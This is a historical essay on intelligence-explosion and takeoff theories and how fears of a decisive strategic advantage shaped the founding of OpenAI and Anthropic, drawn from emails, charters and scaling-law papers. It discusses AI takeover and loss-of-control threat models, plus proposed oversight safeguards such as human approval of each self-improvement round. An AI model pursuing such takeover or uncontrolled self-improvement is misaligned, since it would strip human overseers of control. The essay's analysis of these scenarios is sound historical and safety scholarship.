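Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives his equation for the speed:

dI/dt = O/R

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* ("optimisation power") is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* ("recalcitrance") is how hard it is to improve. Most of the effort comes from people at first, then from the system itself after what Bostrom called the crossover.

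Passing the crossover isn't enough for an explosion. Suppose people supply 10 units of effort, the system supplies effort equal to its intelligence, which starts at 1, and *R* stays at 10. The system reaches the crossover, an intelligence of 10, after six years. The next doubling takes 4.1 years, the one after that takes 5.1, and later ones approach 6.9, so the system settles into ordinary exponential growth. For the doublings to keep getting shorter, *R* has to fall as the system becomes more intelligent, or the system's effort has to grow faster than its intelligence.

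Bostrom therefore needed reasons to expect a low *R*. One was that a machine that had just reached human level could quickly buy more computers and read everything on the internet. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that a project would already have used cheap hardware and text to get that far. Later events supported this objection. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could match people at most tasks.

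Bostrom also argued that the first project to succeed might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. According to a reader's summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), he thought this could happen even without a fast takeoff, and that a lead of some months might be enough.

KatjaGrace (2014) led a discussion of this claim in *Superintelligence 7*. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, replied that this would still give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He agreed that a very fast and surprising jump could produce a decisive advantage. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. The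 importance of getting there before a rival therefore depends heavily on how fast takeoff is expected to be.

### Altman's warning

In early 2015 Altman published a two-part essay, "Machine intelligence", on his blog. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. Like the Singularity Institute in 2010, he argued that the machine could be dangerous without hating us, just as we wash bacteria off our hands without wishing them harm.

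Altman thanked the institute's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, for reading drafts, along with Holden Karnofsky and "especially" Dario Amodei. So before he had a lab to promote, he had discussed the danger with people who knew the older literature well.

Altman called recursive self-improvement "a powerful force" and used it mainly to argue that nobody could be confident about when superhuman machines would arrive. He thought they were probably decades away, but that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", so it was hard to have a strong opinion about whether they were ten years away or a hundred. He added that the change might also be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

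He loosely called progress a "double exponential" because people were improving programs and computers exponentially, and self-improving software would also improve itself exponentially. But if people double a program's abilities every year and the program doubles them again, its abilities quadruple every year, which is still ordinary exponential growth. A double exponential requires the growth rate itself to rise exponentially. This could happen if a self-improving program ran on computers that kept getting exponentially faster, because each round of improvement would take less time.

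In the second part, Altman asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman machines. He wanted them to:

- watch for groups that were training such a machine or getting significant help from one, and have companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do;
- require safeguards beyond a certain level, such as computers with no network connection, outside review of some code, and human intervention before self-improving software could begin each new round;
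- require the first such machine to avoid harming humanity, to detect others without acting against them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world;
- fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research;
- work out how people could eventually live with such machines, perhaps by merging with them.

If the requirement for human intervention meant that a person had to approve every round of the feedback loop, the loop could run no faster than people could check it, much as the late neutrons kept Fermi's reactor slow. Altman was not very optimistic about the safeguards, and thought they might only prevent accidents. His rules for the first machine have a more obvious flaw, because a machine that may not act against other machines can't protect anyone from a second one built without such rules. He also admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules.

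### From regulation to a rival lab

Most of what we know about OpenAI's founding comes from emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI email archives* collects the emails from the court file and those OpenAI published itself. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world.

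A month later Altman proposed the mission of creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". A future in which many people had such power seemed safest to him. Seven to ten researchers would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

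The same letter mentions a planned public letter on regulation, which Altman wanted to release once the lab was under way. Within a few months, his first priority had changed from restricting whoever built the machine to building it.

Altman's reasoning resembles Vinge's 1993 argument that a ban ensures someone else gets the technology first, and it has the same weakness. He went from believing that nobody could stop the technology to believing that his group should build it first, without asking whether a second serious project would make the first one hurry. He didn't mention self-improvement in the letters of May and June, but he had written about it publicly a few months before, so it is reasonable to read them as reflecting a belief that progress could suddenly accelerate.

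Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind, which he had invested in before Google bought it. In later interviews he has traced OpenAI to late-night arguments with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says did not take AI safety seriously enough and called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to machines. Musk was competing with both OpenAI and Google by the time he gave these accounts. His letters from the time are better evidence, and they support at least his claim that he was afraid. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in February 2016, adding that it would be really bad news if a company with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He thought DeepMind's chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years.

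Musk wrote as one would expect of someone who believed the first project could gain a decisive advantage. He had no AI product to protect at OpenAI and was giving it money, so his alarming language is harder to explain as an ordinary businessman's response to a strong competitor.

The researchers gave up money too. The founding team's first offers were $175,000 a year, and OpenAI added $100,000 after hearing that DeepMind planned huge counter-offers. One founder, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI also gave its founders stock in Y Combinator, which made the sacrifice smaller. The researchers may have wanted to prevent a dangerous monopoly, or simply to do research with friends and publish it freely.

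### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, and Conn (2015) reproduced the announcement for the Future of Life Institute the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*. It describes a non-profit that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to make money. OpenAI wrote that AI systems might eventually reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", and could do enormous good or damage. It argued that when this happened, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

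Altman's essay was about superhuman machines, but the announcement discusses AI only up to human level. It does not mention self-improvement, takeoff or extinction, so a reader who knew only this text would have had no reason to connect OpenAI with Good's argument.

The letters suggest that the reason was recruitment. Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, told Musk in November that the message should appeal above all to researchers they wanted to hire. Musk wrote on 8 December that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Many AI researchers still thought talk of superintelligence was silly, and DeepMind's founders had been careful about discussing it for similar reasons. So the announcement is poor evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed.

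Altman and Musk were more open in interviews. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but that everyone would be able to use it instead of "just Google". Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few.

The funding was also partly a signal. Brockman's draft mentioned $100 million, which Musk said would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. Two months later, Altman asked Musk for a more modest $20 million a year for three years, according to the Tech Emails Files, an index of documents from the lawsuit.

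The announcement originally said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that wording the next day. The version now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), omits "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording left room for OpenAI to withhold AI that could not be distributed safely.

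### Why a fast takeoff makes openness dangerous

Altman argued that openness protected against concentrated power. He told Levy that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs could do the same. If there were only one AI, "a billion times more powerful than anything else", and it went wrong or fell into bad hands, nothing could counteract it.

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the announcement six days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr Good, giving him a lead. But if Dr Good publishes everything he discovers, Dr Amoral can download it and run it on a supercomputer while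 Dr Good is still testing.

This is most dangerous in what Alexander called a hard takeoff, in which an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He gave two reasons to think this possible. First, evolution took about twenty million years to get from animals with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. Second, the birth canal limits the size of a human brain, whereas programmers can enlarge an artificial one by changing a number. In a hard takeoff, little time would pass between the first useful AI and the loss of control, so giving everyone an AI would achieve little. Tests on the cow-level system would also not show how its superhuman successor would behave.

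Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he argued that in a slow takeoff, governments could deal with a company that was becoming too powerful, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. A company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to react, and openness would be most dangerous in that case.

This is a good argument, but it leaves out the cases in between. Over two or three years, a company with an obedient AI might gain an overwhelming lead while the government acted slowly or hoped to share in the benefits. Alexander also assumed that Dr Amoral could get a big enough computer. If the best systems cost billions to train, published methods are useful mainly to a few rich companies and states.

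On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in court documents sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director and a leading expert on neural networks, replied 48 minutes later. He accurately described the danger that, if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with "access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and said it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup."

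The letter is the clearest evidence that the possibility of a fast takeoff affected OpenAI's plans. Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a fast takeoff was, but he accepted the possibility as a reason to stop sharing. Altman had proposed a similar limit in November, under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever also said that sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

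OpenAI did not keep this entirely secret. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Later, when OpenAI had 60 staff, it wrote on its mission page that it expected to create "formal processes" for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. But few people who heard the name "OpenAI" would have guessed that its founders already expected it to become less open.

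Another critic thought the lab was a mistake even if it kept its discoveries to itself. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it was alone, because both labs would now have a reason to hurry. The letters give this some support. Two months after the launch, Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and said that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people in the world.

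### Computers, money and control

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce powerful ideas, and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. In an update that month, which OpenAI (2024) published in its dispute with Musk, he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

Sutskever wanted ten times as many graphics chips within two months because researchers could now combine hundreds of chips to run an experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time. Previously, a large cluster let a lab run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university could compete with Google. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game with professional players, and even the simple one-against-one version needed more than a thousand processor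 cores for each experiment.

In July he extended this into a forecast. He thought breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. Faster hardware would therefore allow more breakthroughs, as a bigger particle accelerator does in physics. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or 10,000 times faster after four. With the right algorithm, which he thought would take another two to four years to find, an overnight experiment might then be big enough to give a real chance of "waking up to AGI". He estimated the hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

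The argument about waking up to AGI does not depend on AI improving AI, although it sounds like a fast takeoff. People find the algorithm, and chip designers make the hardware faster. OpenAI's work on self-play comes closer to a feedback loop. Sutskever called it "magical" because competing agents always face opponents at their own level, so their intelligence can increase "without bound". As with DeepMind's chess program, however, the learning method itself did not improve.

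Some of his other predictions were too early. He wrote that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years and that AIs should be consistently winning programming competitions, and neither had happened by 2020. His judgement about computing power was better, and it meant that OpenAI needed far more money than donors were likely to give. That summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should have a for-profit company.

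They then argued about who would control it. Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares, be chief executive and "unequivocally" have initial control, though he said this would change quickly. He suggested a board that might grow to sixteen people "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". According to notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Brockman and Sutskever would not give up the condition that no single person could have absolute control of AGI.

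On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to keep several important concerns to themselves. They warned that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create one, and said it therefore made no sense to design a company that would let Musk do the same. They also questioned Altman's motives, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main aim. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman committed to staying.

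The dispute was partly about shares and titles. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. But they were also willing to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire to work with Musk, yet they risked losing him, their main funder, over what would happen after AGI. The letter makes much more sense if they believed that whoever controlled the first AGI might control everything else. This is Bostrom's decisive advantage, which could come from an intelligence explosion or from a very capable machine that never improved itself.

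OpenAI remained a non-profit for the time being. In January 2018 Musk told its leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, advised him to attach the lab to Tesla, which could fund it. Karpathy also argued against openness on commercial grounds, saying that Google could easily copy any published advance and use it on a larger scale, so OpenAI might be helping its biggest rival for free. Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis.

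### The Charter

In January 2018, Brockman wrote in a reply to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". This was an early version of what became OpenAI's best-known promise. OpenAI published a Charter in April, and Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, included it in testimony to Congress that month (Clark, 2018).

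The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a much lower standard than Good's for an ultraintelligent machine, which had to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. The Charter's definition doesn't mention self-improvement, but AI research is economically valuable work, and a system that met the definition might well be able to do it.

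Under the first principle, OpenAI would use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and avoid helping anyone to "unduly concentrate power". This was the old argument for openness, but OpenAI now promised to distribute the benefits instead of the technology.

The second principle, long-term safety, is the one most relevant to a takeoff. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

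Companies almost never promise to help a competitor that is about to win. In most industries the promise would be pointless, since the second company to make a good aeroplane can still sell it, and both can correct faults afterwards. OpenAI's promise makes sense if the first AGI could change the world before anybody had time to fix it, because a few more months for safety would then be worth more than winning. A fast takeoff would have this effect, but so would a machine that was extremely powerful from the start. The clause therefore fits well with a belief in a fast takeoff but does not prove that OpenAI held one.

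OpenAI could also easily escape the promise, because it would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to success. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, but months earlier Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had all suspected that its chief executive might become a dictator. And if two labs were about equally advanced, each could expect the other to step aside.

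The third principle is that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This conflicts with the second principle, since a lab that stays at the frontier gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which makes a late race more likely. OpenAI accepted that risk for years, and its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival applied only to about the last two years before AGI.

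Under the Charter's fourth principle, OpenAI would cooperate with other institutions and publish most of its research for now, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sutskever had described the same policy in January 2016, but the Charter omits his remark about recruitment. He had tied the policy to a hard takeoff, whereas the Charter gives a reason that anyone worried about misuse could accept.

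The company's views later changed. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. They also put more weight on prosperity and the economy, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*.

### The capped-profit company

Altman told Zilis that by spring 2018 the Dota program was improving so quickly that some staff worried AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. OpenAI still had no way to pay for the computers it needed. It had considered selling a digital currency, an idea that troubled members of its safety team and that Musk refused to support. Altman then began to design an investment with a fixed maximum return.

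OpenAI (2019) announced the resulting company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. OpenAI needed to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the original non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and members with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board included Karnofsky, once a critic of the Singularity Institute.

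A cap on returns of 100 times the investment costs investors nothing unless the company becomes one of the most successful in history. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe them. The cap was a large gift to humanity if the founders believed this, and otherwise a way to raise money and keep a charitable image while giving up little. Most of them probably thought enormous profits were possible and wanted a limit in place before anyone stood to lose a fortune because of it.

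The announcement mentions AGI's "potential to cause rapid change" without explaining why the change would be rapid, and gives three ways it could go wrong: machines might pursue goals that their operators had specified badly, malicious people might take over deployed systems, or the economy might grow out of control without improving people's lives. OpenAI also repeated its willingness to merge with another project to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. *The OpenAI Mission*, which Brockman and Sutskever posted the same day, mainly compares AGI to "a hyper-effective company", which can do great good or great harm depending on its goals. Their argument did not involve an AI redesigning itself. They wrote that powerful systems are hard to change once people have started using them, so the time to deal with the risks was before AGI existed.

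The case for computing power doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either. OpenAI wanted bigger computers because bigger experiments had worked better, and it would have wanted them even if AI could never do research. The belief in a fast takeoff explains more about why the founders thought they had to keep up with Google instead of leaving the expensive work to a company that could easily afford it.

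Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. That October, Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*). For comparison, the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion a year.

Altman gave another reason for the cap in 2025, when OpenAI was giving it up. He wrote that the structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". This explanation is a recollection, and it suited a company that wanted fewer restrictions on its investors' profits. But it is consistent with the letters of 2015 to 2017, in which the founders repeatedly wrote as if a single project might win everything.

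## Anthropic: from self-improving code to scaling, 2019–2023

When OpenAI set out to raise billions for bigger computers in 2019, it could not yet predict how much it would gain from them. In January 2020, ten of its researchers published formulas for predicting this. Four of them, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, helped found Anthropic a year later. The ten researchers' results also suggested a different way for an intelligence explosion to begin.

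### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained neural networks to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the web. They measured each network's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A network that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. When data was plentiful, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N*, the numbers that training adjusts:

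L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

*N_c* is a constant, about 88 trillion in these experiments. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The largest network in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.3, or a typical probability of 10 per cent for the right token. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained next, had more than 173 billion parameters, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.6, or a probability of 20 per cent. Doubling the probability from 10 to 20 per cent therefore requires a network over a hundred times as large.

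The formulas for data and computing power are also power laws, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. The returns diminished steeply but regularly, and the trend for computing power held over eight orders of magnitude. A company could train some small models, extend the line on a graph and estimate the loss of a model costing a thousand times more before seeking funding for it.

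The design of the network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. This counts against Yudkowsky's design of many specialised parts and his complaint about "physics envy" (many of Anthropic's founders were physicists).

Nobody has derived these laws from a deeper theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local rules of thumb, because different experimental conditions give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trends had to break down by that point.

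A lower loss also isn't valuable in itself. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Dario Amodei gave an example in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). A model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80 per cent of the sums right. He thought this might be a useful analogy for what happens as models approach human level, though he wasn't sure. The example gives a reason to expect sudden progress without relying on I. J. Good's argument, since people would cause the jump by training a larger model.

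### Self-improvement moves to the end

On this view, people and money drive progress until models are good enough to do research. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the computing power used for the largest models grew tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. Chips that double in power every two years would account for only about 1.4-fold growth a year. The remaining factor of seven must have come mostly from buying more chips, using chips better suited to AI and running them for longer.

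Lucas Perry, who interviewed the Amodeis, asked whether a model with an amateur's grasp of computer science could already improve itself and reach "escape velocity". Dario Amodei replied that developers could use a model's own abilities to train it, as DeepMind had done with its Go program AlphaGo. He regarded this as one more training method to apply on top of a large model. He said that a system that decided for itself how to make better versions of itself might be "someday the end of this process", but that nobody could build one yet.

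Scaling abandons much of Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI, a small program that would understand and rewrite its own code. A large network's abilities depend on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and nobody can yet read them the way a programmer reads code. To improve itself substantially, a model has to do roughly what its makers did: write training code, gather data, run experiments and train a successor on many chips. Its progress then depends on money, electricity and months-long training runs. If the scaling laws are a good guide, the kind of small team Yudkowsky had planned, with a clever theory and rented computers, could not keep up.

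The feedback loop remains, as does the idea of starting with a general mind of poor quality, and programming is still an important early skill. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the loop was already beginning, because models that write code were making its researchers more productive. Its other example was Constitutional AI, a training method in which one copy of a model criticises another copy's answers using a written list of principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. Anthropic thought such feedback could make the transition to AI with broader abilities than ours "especially swift".

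Scaling may even make AI research easier to automate. Anthropic argued in 2026 that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. A model can help with this routine work long before it can invent a new theory. But if the next large advance needs a new theory, a model that is good only at routine work will not supply it.

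Anthropic's account differs from seed AI mainly in the order of events. Yudkowsky planned for a weak program to become intelligent by improving itself. In Anthropic's account, people first make the program intelligent by other means, and it may then speed up its own development. Good's 1965 paper is closer to Anthropic's version, since he expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine.

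### Amodei's doubts in 2011

Amodei questioned the Singularity Institute's view of AI ten years before he co-founded Anthropic. On 10 May 2011, he joined Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn on their first phone call about that view. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) produced an edited transcript of the call and added their later emails.

Amodei suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might soon discover something that changed everyone's opinion about intelligent systems, and wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and start-ups. Amodei's guess was a good one, since he later recalled that results in 2012 and 2013 from Google's researchers and others had persuaded him to move from neuroscience into AI.

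Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the steps people took to defuse it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". Critics now make a similar complaint about Anthropic.

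In the emails, Karnofsky doubted that a fast takeoff had to involve a program rewriting its own source code. He expected people and programs to work together. He also thought that nobody could build a program that could improve its general intelligence without first understanding what general intelligence is. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions of an AI to help build later ones, if only because software teams always want more programmers. Karnofsky was right that people would stay involved for a long time. But language models learned to program before anyone had a satisfactory theory of intelligence, and their developers used them to help build later models, as Tallinn had predicted.

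### The founding of Anthropic

Daniela Amodei said in the 2022 interview that seven people left OpenAI together in early 2021. Because of the pandemic, they met in back gardens, masked and six feet apart. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other employees joined them.

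Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021 and said it would build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" (Anthropic, 2021). The announcement doesn't mention superintelligence or self-improvement, or explain why the founders left OpenAI.

The founders' later explanations for leaving OpenAI changed somewhat over time. In 2022 the Amodeis described a "focused research bet" on scaling and safety together. They had been making that bet inside a larger organisation and wanted an organisation where every decision served it. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario said the group had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that adding computing power would keep improving models. They also believed that this would not give models good values, so alignment work was also needed. By June 2026 he was blunter, and Business Today (2026)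 quotes him asking why anyone would argue with people they don't trust and whose vision they don't share.

These explanations are compatible, but the founders' reasons for tact changed over time. In 2022 Anthropic had no product and little to gain from a quarrel, whereas by 2026 it was competing with OpenAI for customers. Scaling alone doesn't convincingly explain why they left OpenAI, which had just trained GPT-3, so the disagreement was probably about safety and who could be trusted with it. That fits the later account.

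The founders could disagree about this without expecting an intelligence explosion. Dario said in 2022 that part of their motivation was fear of generally intelligent systems that people could not stop. But he wasn't sure it was useful to talk much about this, and preferred to study problems that models already had. For example, the largest models of the day could give a false answer and keep defending it.

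Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission. Stanford GSB (2026) describes it as having a legal duty to balance the two. Daniela gave the example that if the company considered a language model unsafe, shareholders could not successfully sue it for doing more research instead of selling the model. This protects managers who want to give up profits for safety, but it does much less to restrain managers who don't. OpenAI's capped-profit structure was stricter on paper.

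Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In the 2011 emails and call, Tallinn had put the chance of a hard takeoff this century at 10 per cent or more and said that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, whether commercial or not. He could expect to make money from his investment, but he clearly took the possibility of a hard takeoff seriously long before Anthropic gave him a way to profit from it.

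Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, in which Tallinn invested again. Anthropic had about 40 employees by then. According to Fortune (2023), Google invested $300 million in late 2022 for an estimated 10 per cent of the company, and Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion. The two companies' investments are poor evidence that they believed in an intelligence explosion, since both sell computing power and had commercial reasons to back a leading AI developer.

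### "Core Views on AI Safety"

On 8 March 2023, Anthropic published "Core Views on AI Safety", its fullest early statement of its beliefs. The company wrote that its founders expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within ten years, and were not confident that this would go well.

The forecast relied mainly on computing power. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used another 50 times as much. It expected a further thousandfold increase over the next five years. Many of its staff felt this could bring human-level performance at most tasks. With the 2020 exponent, a thousandfold increase would cut the loss by about 29 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The formula does not predict what a model with that loss could do,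 and Anthropic admitted that this part of the forecast required intuition. It claimed only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was greater than 10 per cent.

"Core Views" mentions feedback from AI to AI research only after this argument, as something that could make rapid progress even faster. Its forecast does not depend on that feedback, unlike Yudkowsky's plan for the Singularity Institute, which would have made no sense without self-improvement.

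The argument about safety explains why the company builds large models at all. Anthropic gave several reasons for studying models at the frontier, meaning the most capable ones in existence:

- Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, work only with large models.
- Researchers need to see how dangers and remedies change as models grow.
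- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it will probably take large models to prove it.

Anthropic added that using another company's model through a paid API would not be enough, because researchers need to examine and retrain the network itself. These are good reasons to give safety researchers full access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to start another company to build them, since an existing lab or a government could in principle provide the access. Anthropic's founders, however, had worked at such a lab and decided to leave.

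Anthropic didn't know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If it was easy, existing methods might be almost enough. If it was hard but possible, Anthropic hoped to find better methods. If it was practically impossible, the company would try to prove this and help stop the development of dangerous AI. It warned that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems existed.

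If AI research done by AI makes the last stage "especially swift", as Anthropic thought it might, researchers will have the least time for safety experiments when they need them most. The same difficulty with learning about safety by experiment weakened Ben Goertzel's case for building early AI systems.

### Too far ahead to catch

A month after "Core Views", the news site TechCrunch obtained documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic planned to raise up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. In the documents, Anthropic predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy (AIwire, 2023). It also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

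The quoted passage doesn't give a reason for its prediction. The company with the best model might earn the most money and use it to train the next one. Or the best model might do research and help build a successor before rivals can. Only the second explanation requires AI to speed up AI research, although anyone who expected that would have found the prediction easier to believe. In either case, the passage is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed, because the company was asking for money and the claim gave investors a reason to hurry.

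It also seems to conflict with what Dario Amodei had said thirteen months earlier, in March 2022, when he thought Anthropic should not race ahead, build models far larger than other organisations' or stir up excitement about them. The two statements are compatible if "anyone" meant newcomers and Anthropic planned to keep pace with OpenAI without overtaking it. But an investor would naturally have taken "anyone" to include OpenAI.

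By late 2026 no company had an insurmountable lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the top, and the best openly available models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind. Even where Anthropic had a clear lead, it did not expect to keep it. In a leaked draft that Fortune (2026) reported on in March, the company described an unreleased model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", but also said that many more such models would follow.

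The prediction has held up better if it was about newcomers, since the same three companies were already among the leaders in 2023. It also concerned the generations after 2026, which do not exist yet. But the document predicted that the leaders would be far ahead by now, and their lead is small.

### Does a careful competitor speed up the race?

An obvious objection to Anthropic is that a new lab makes its rivals hurry, whatever its founders intend. OpenAI had faced the same criticism. In *Anthropic*, his notes on "Core Views", Matuschak complained that the essay ignored the strong incentives that founders, funders and employees would have to go faster. He also said it did not explain how Anthropic would affect other labs, or why they would pay attention to its safety research.

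Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem. It wrote that research meant to improve safety must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete models. It therefore generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

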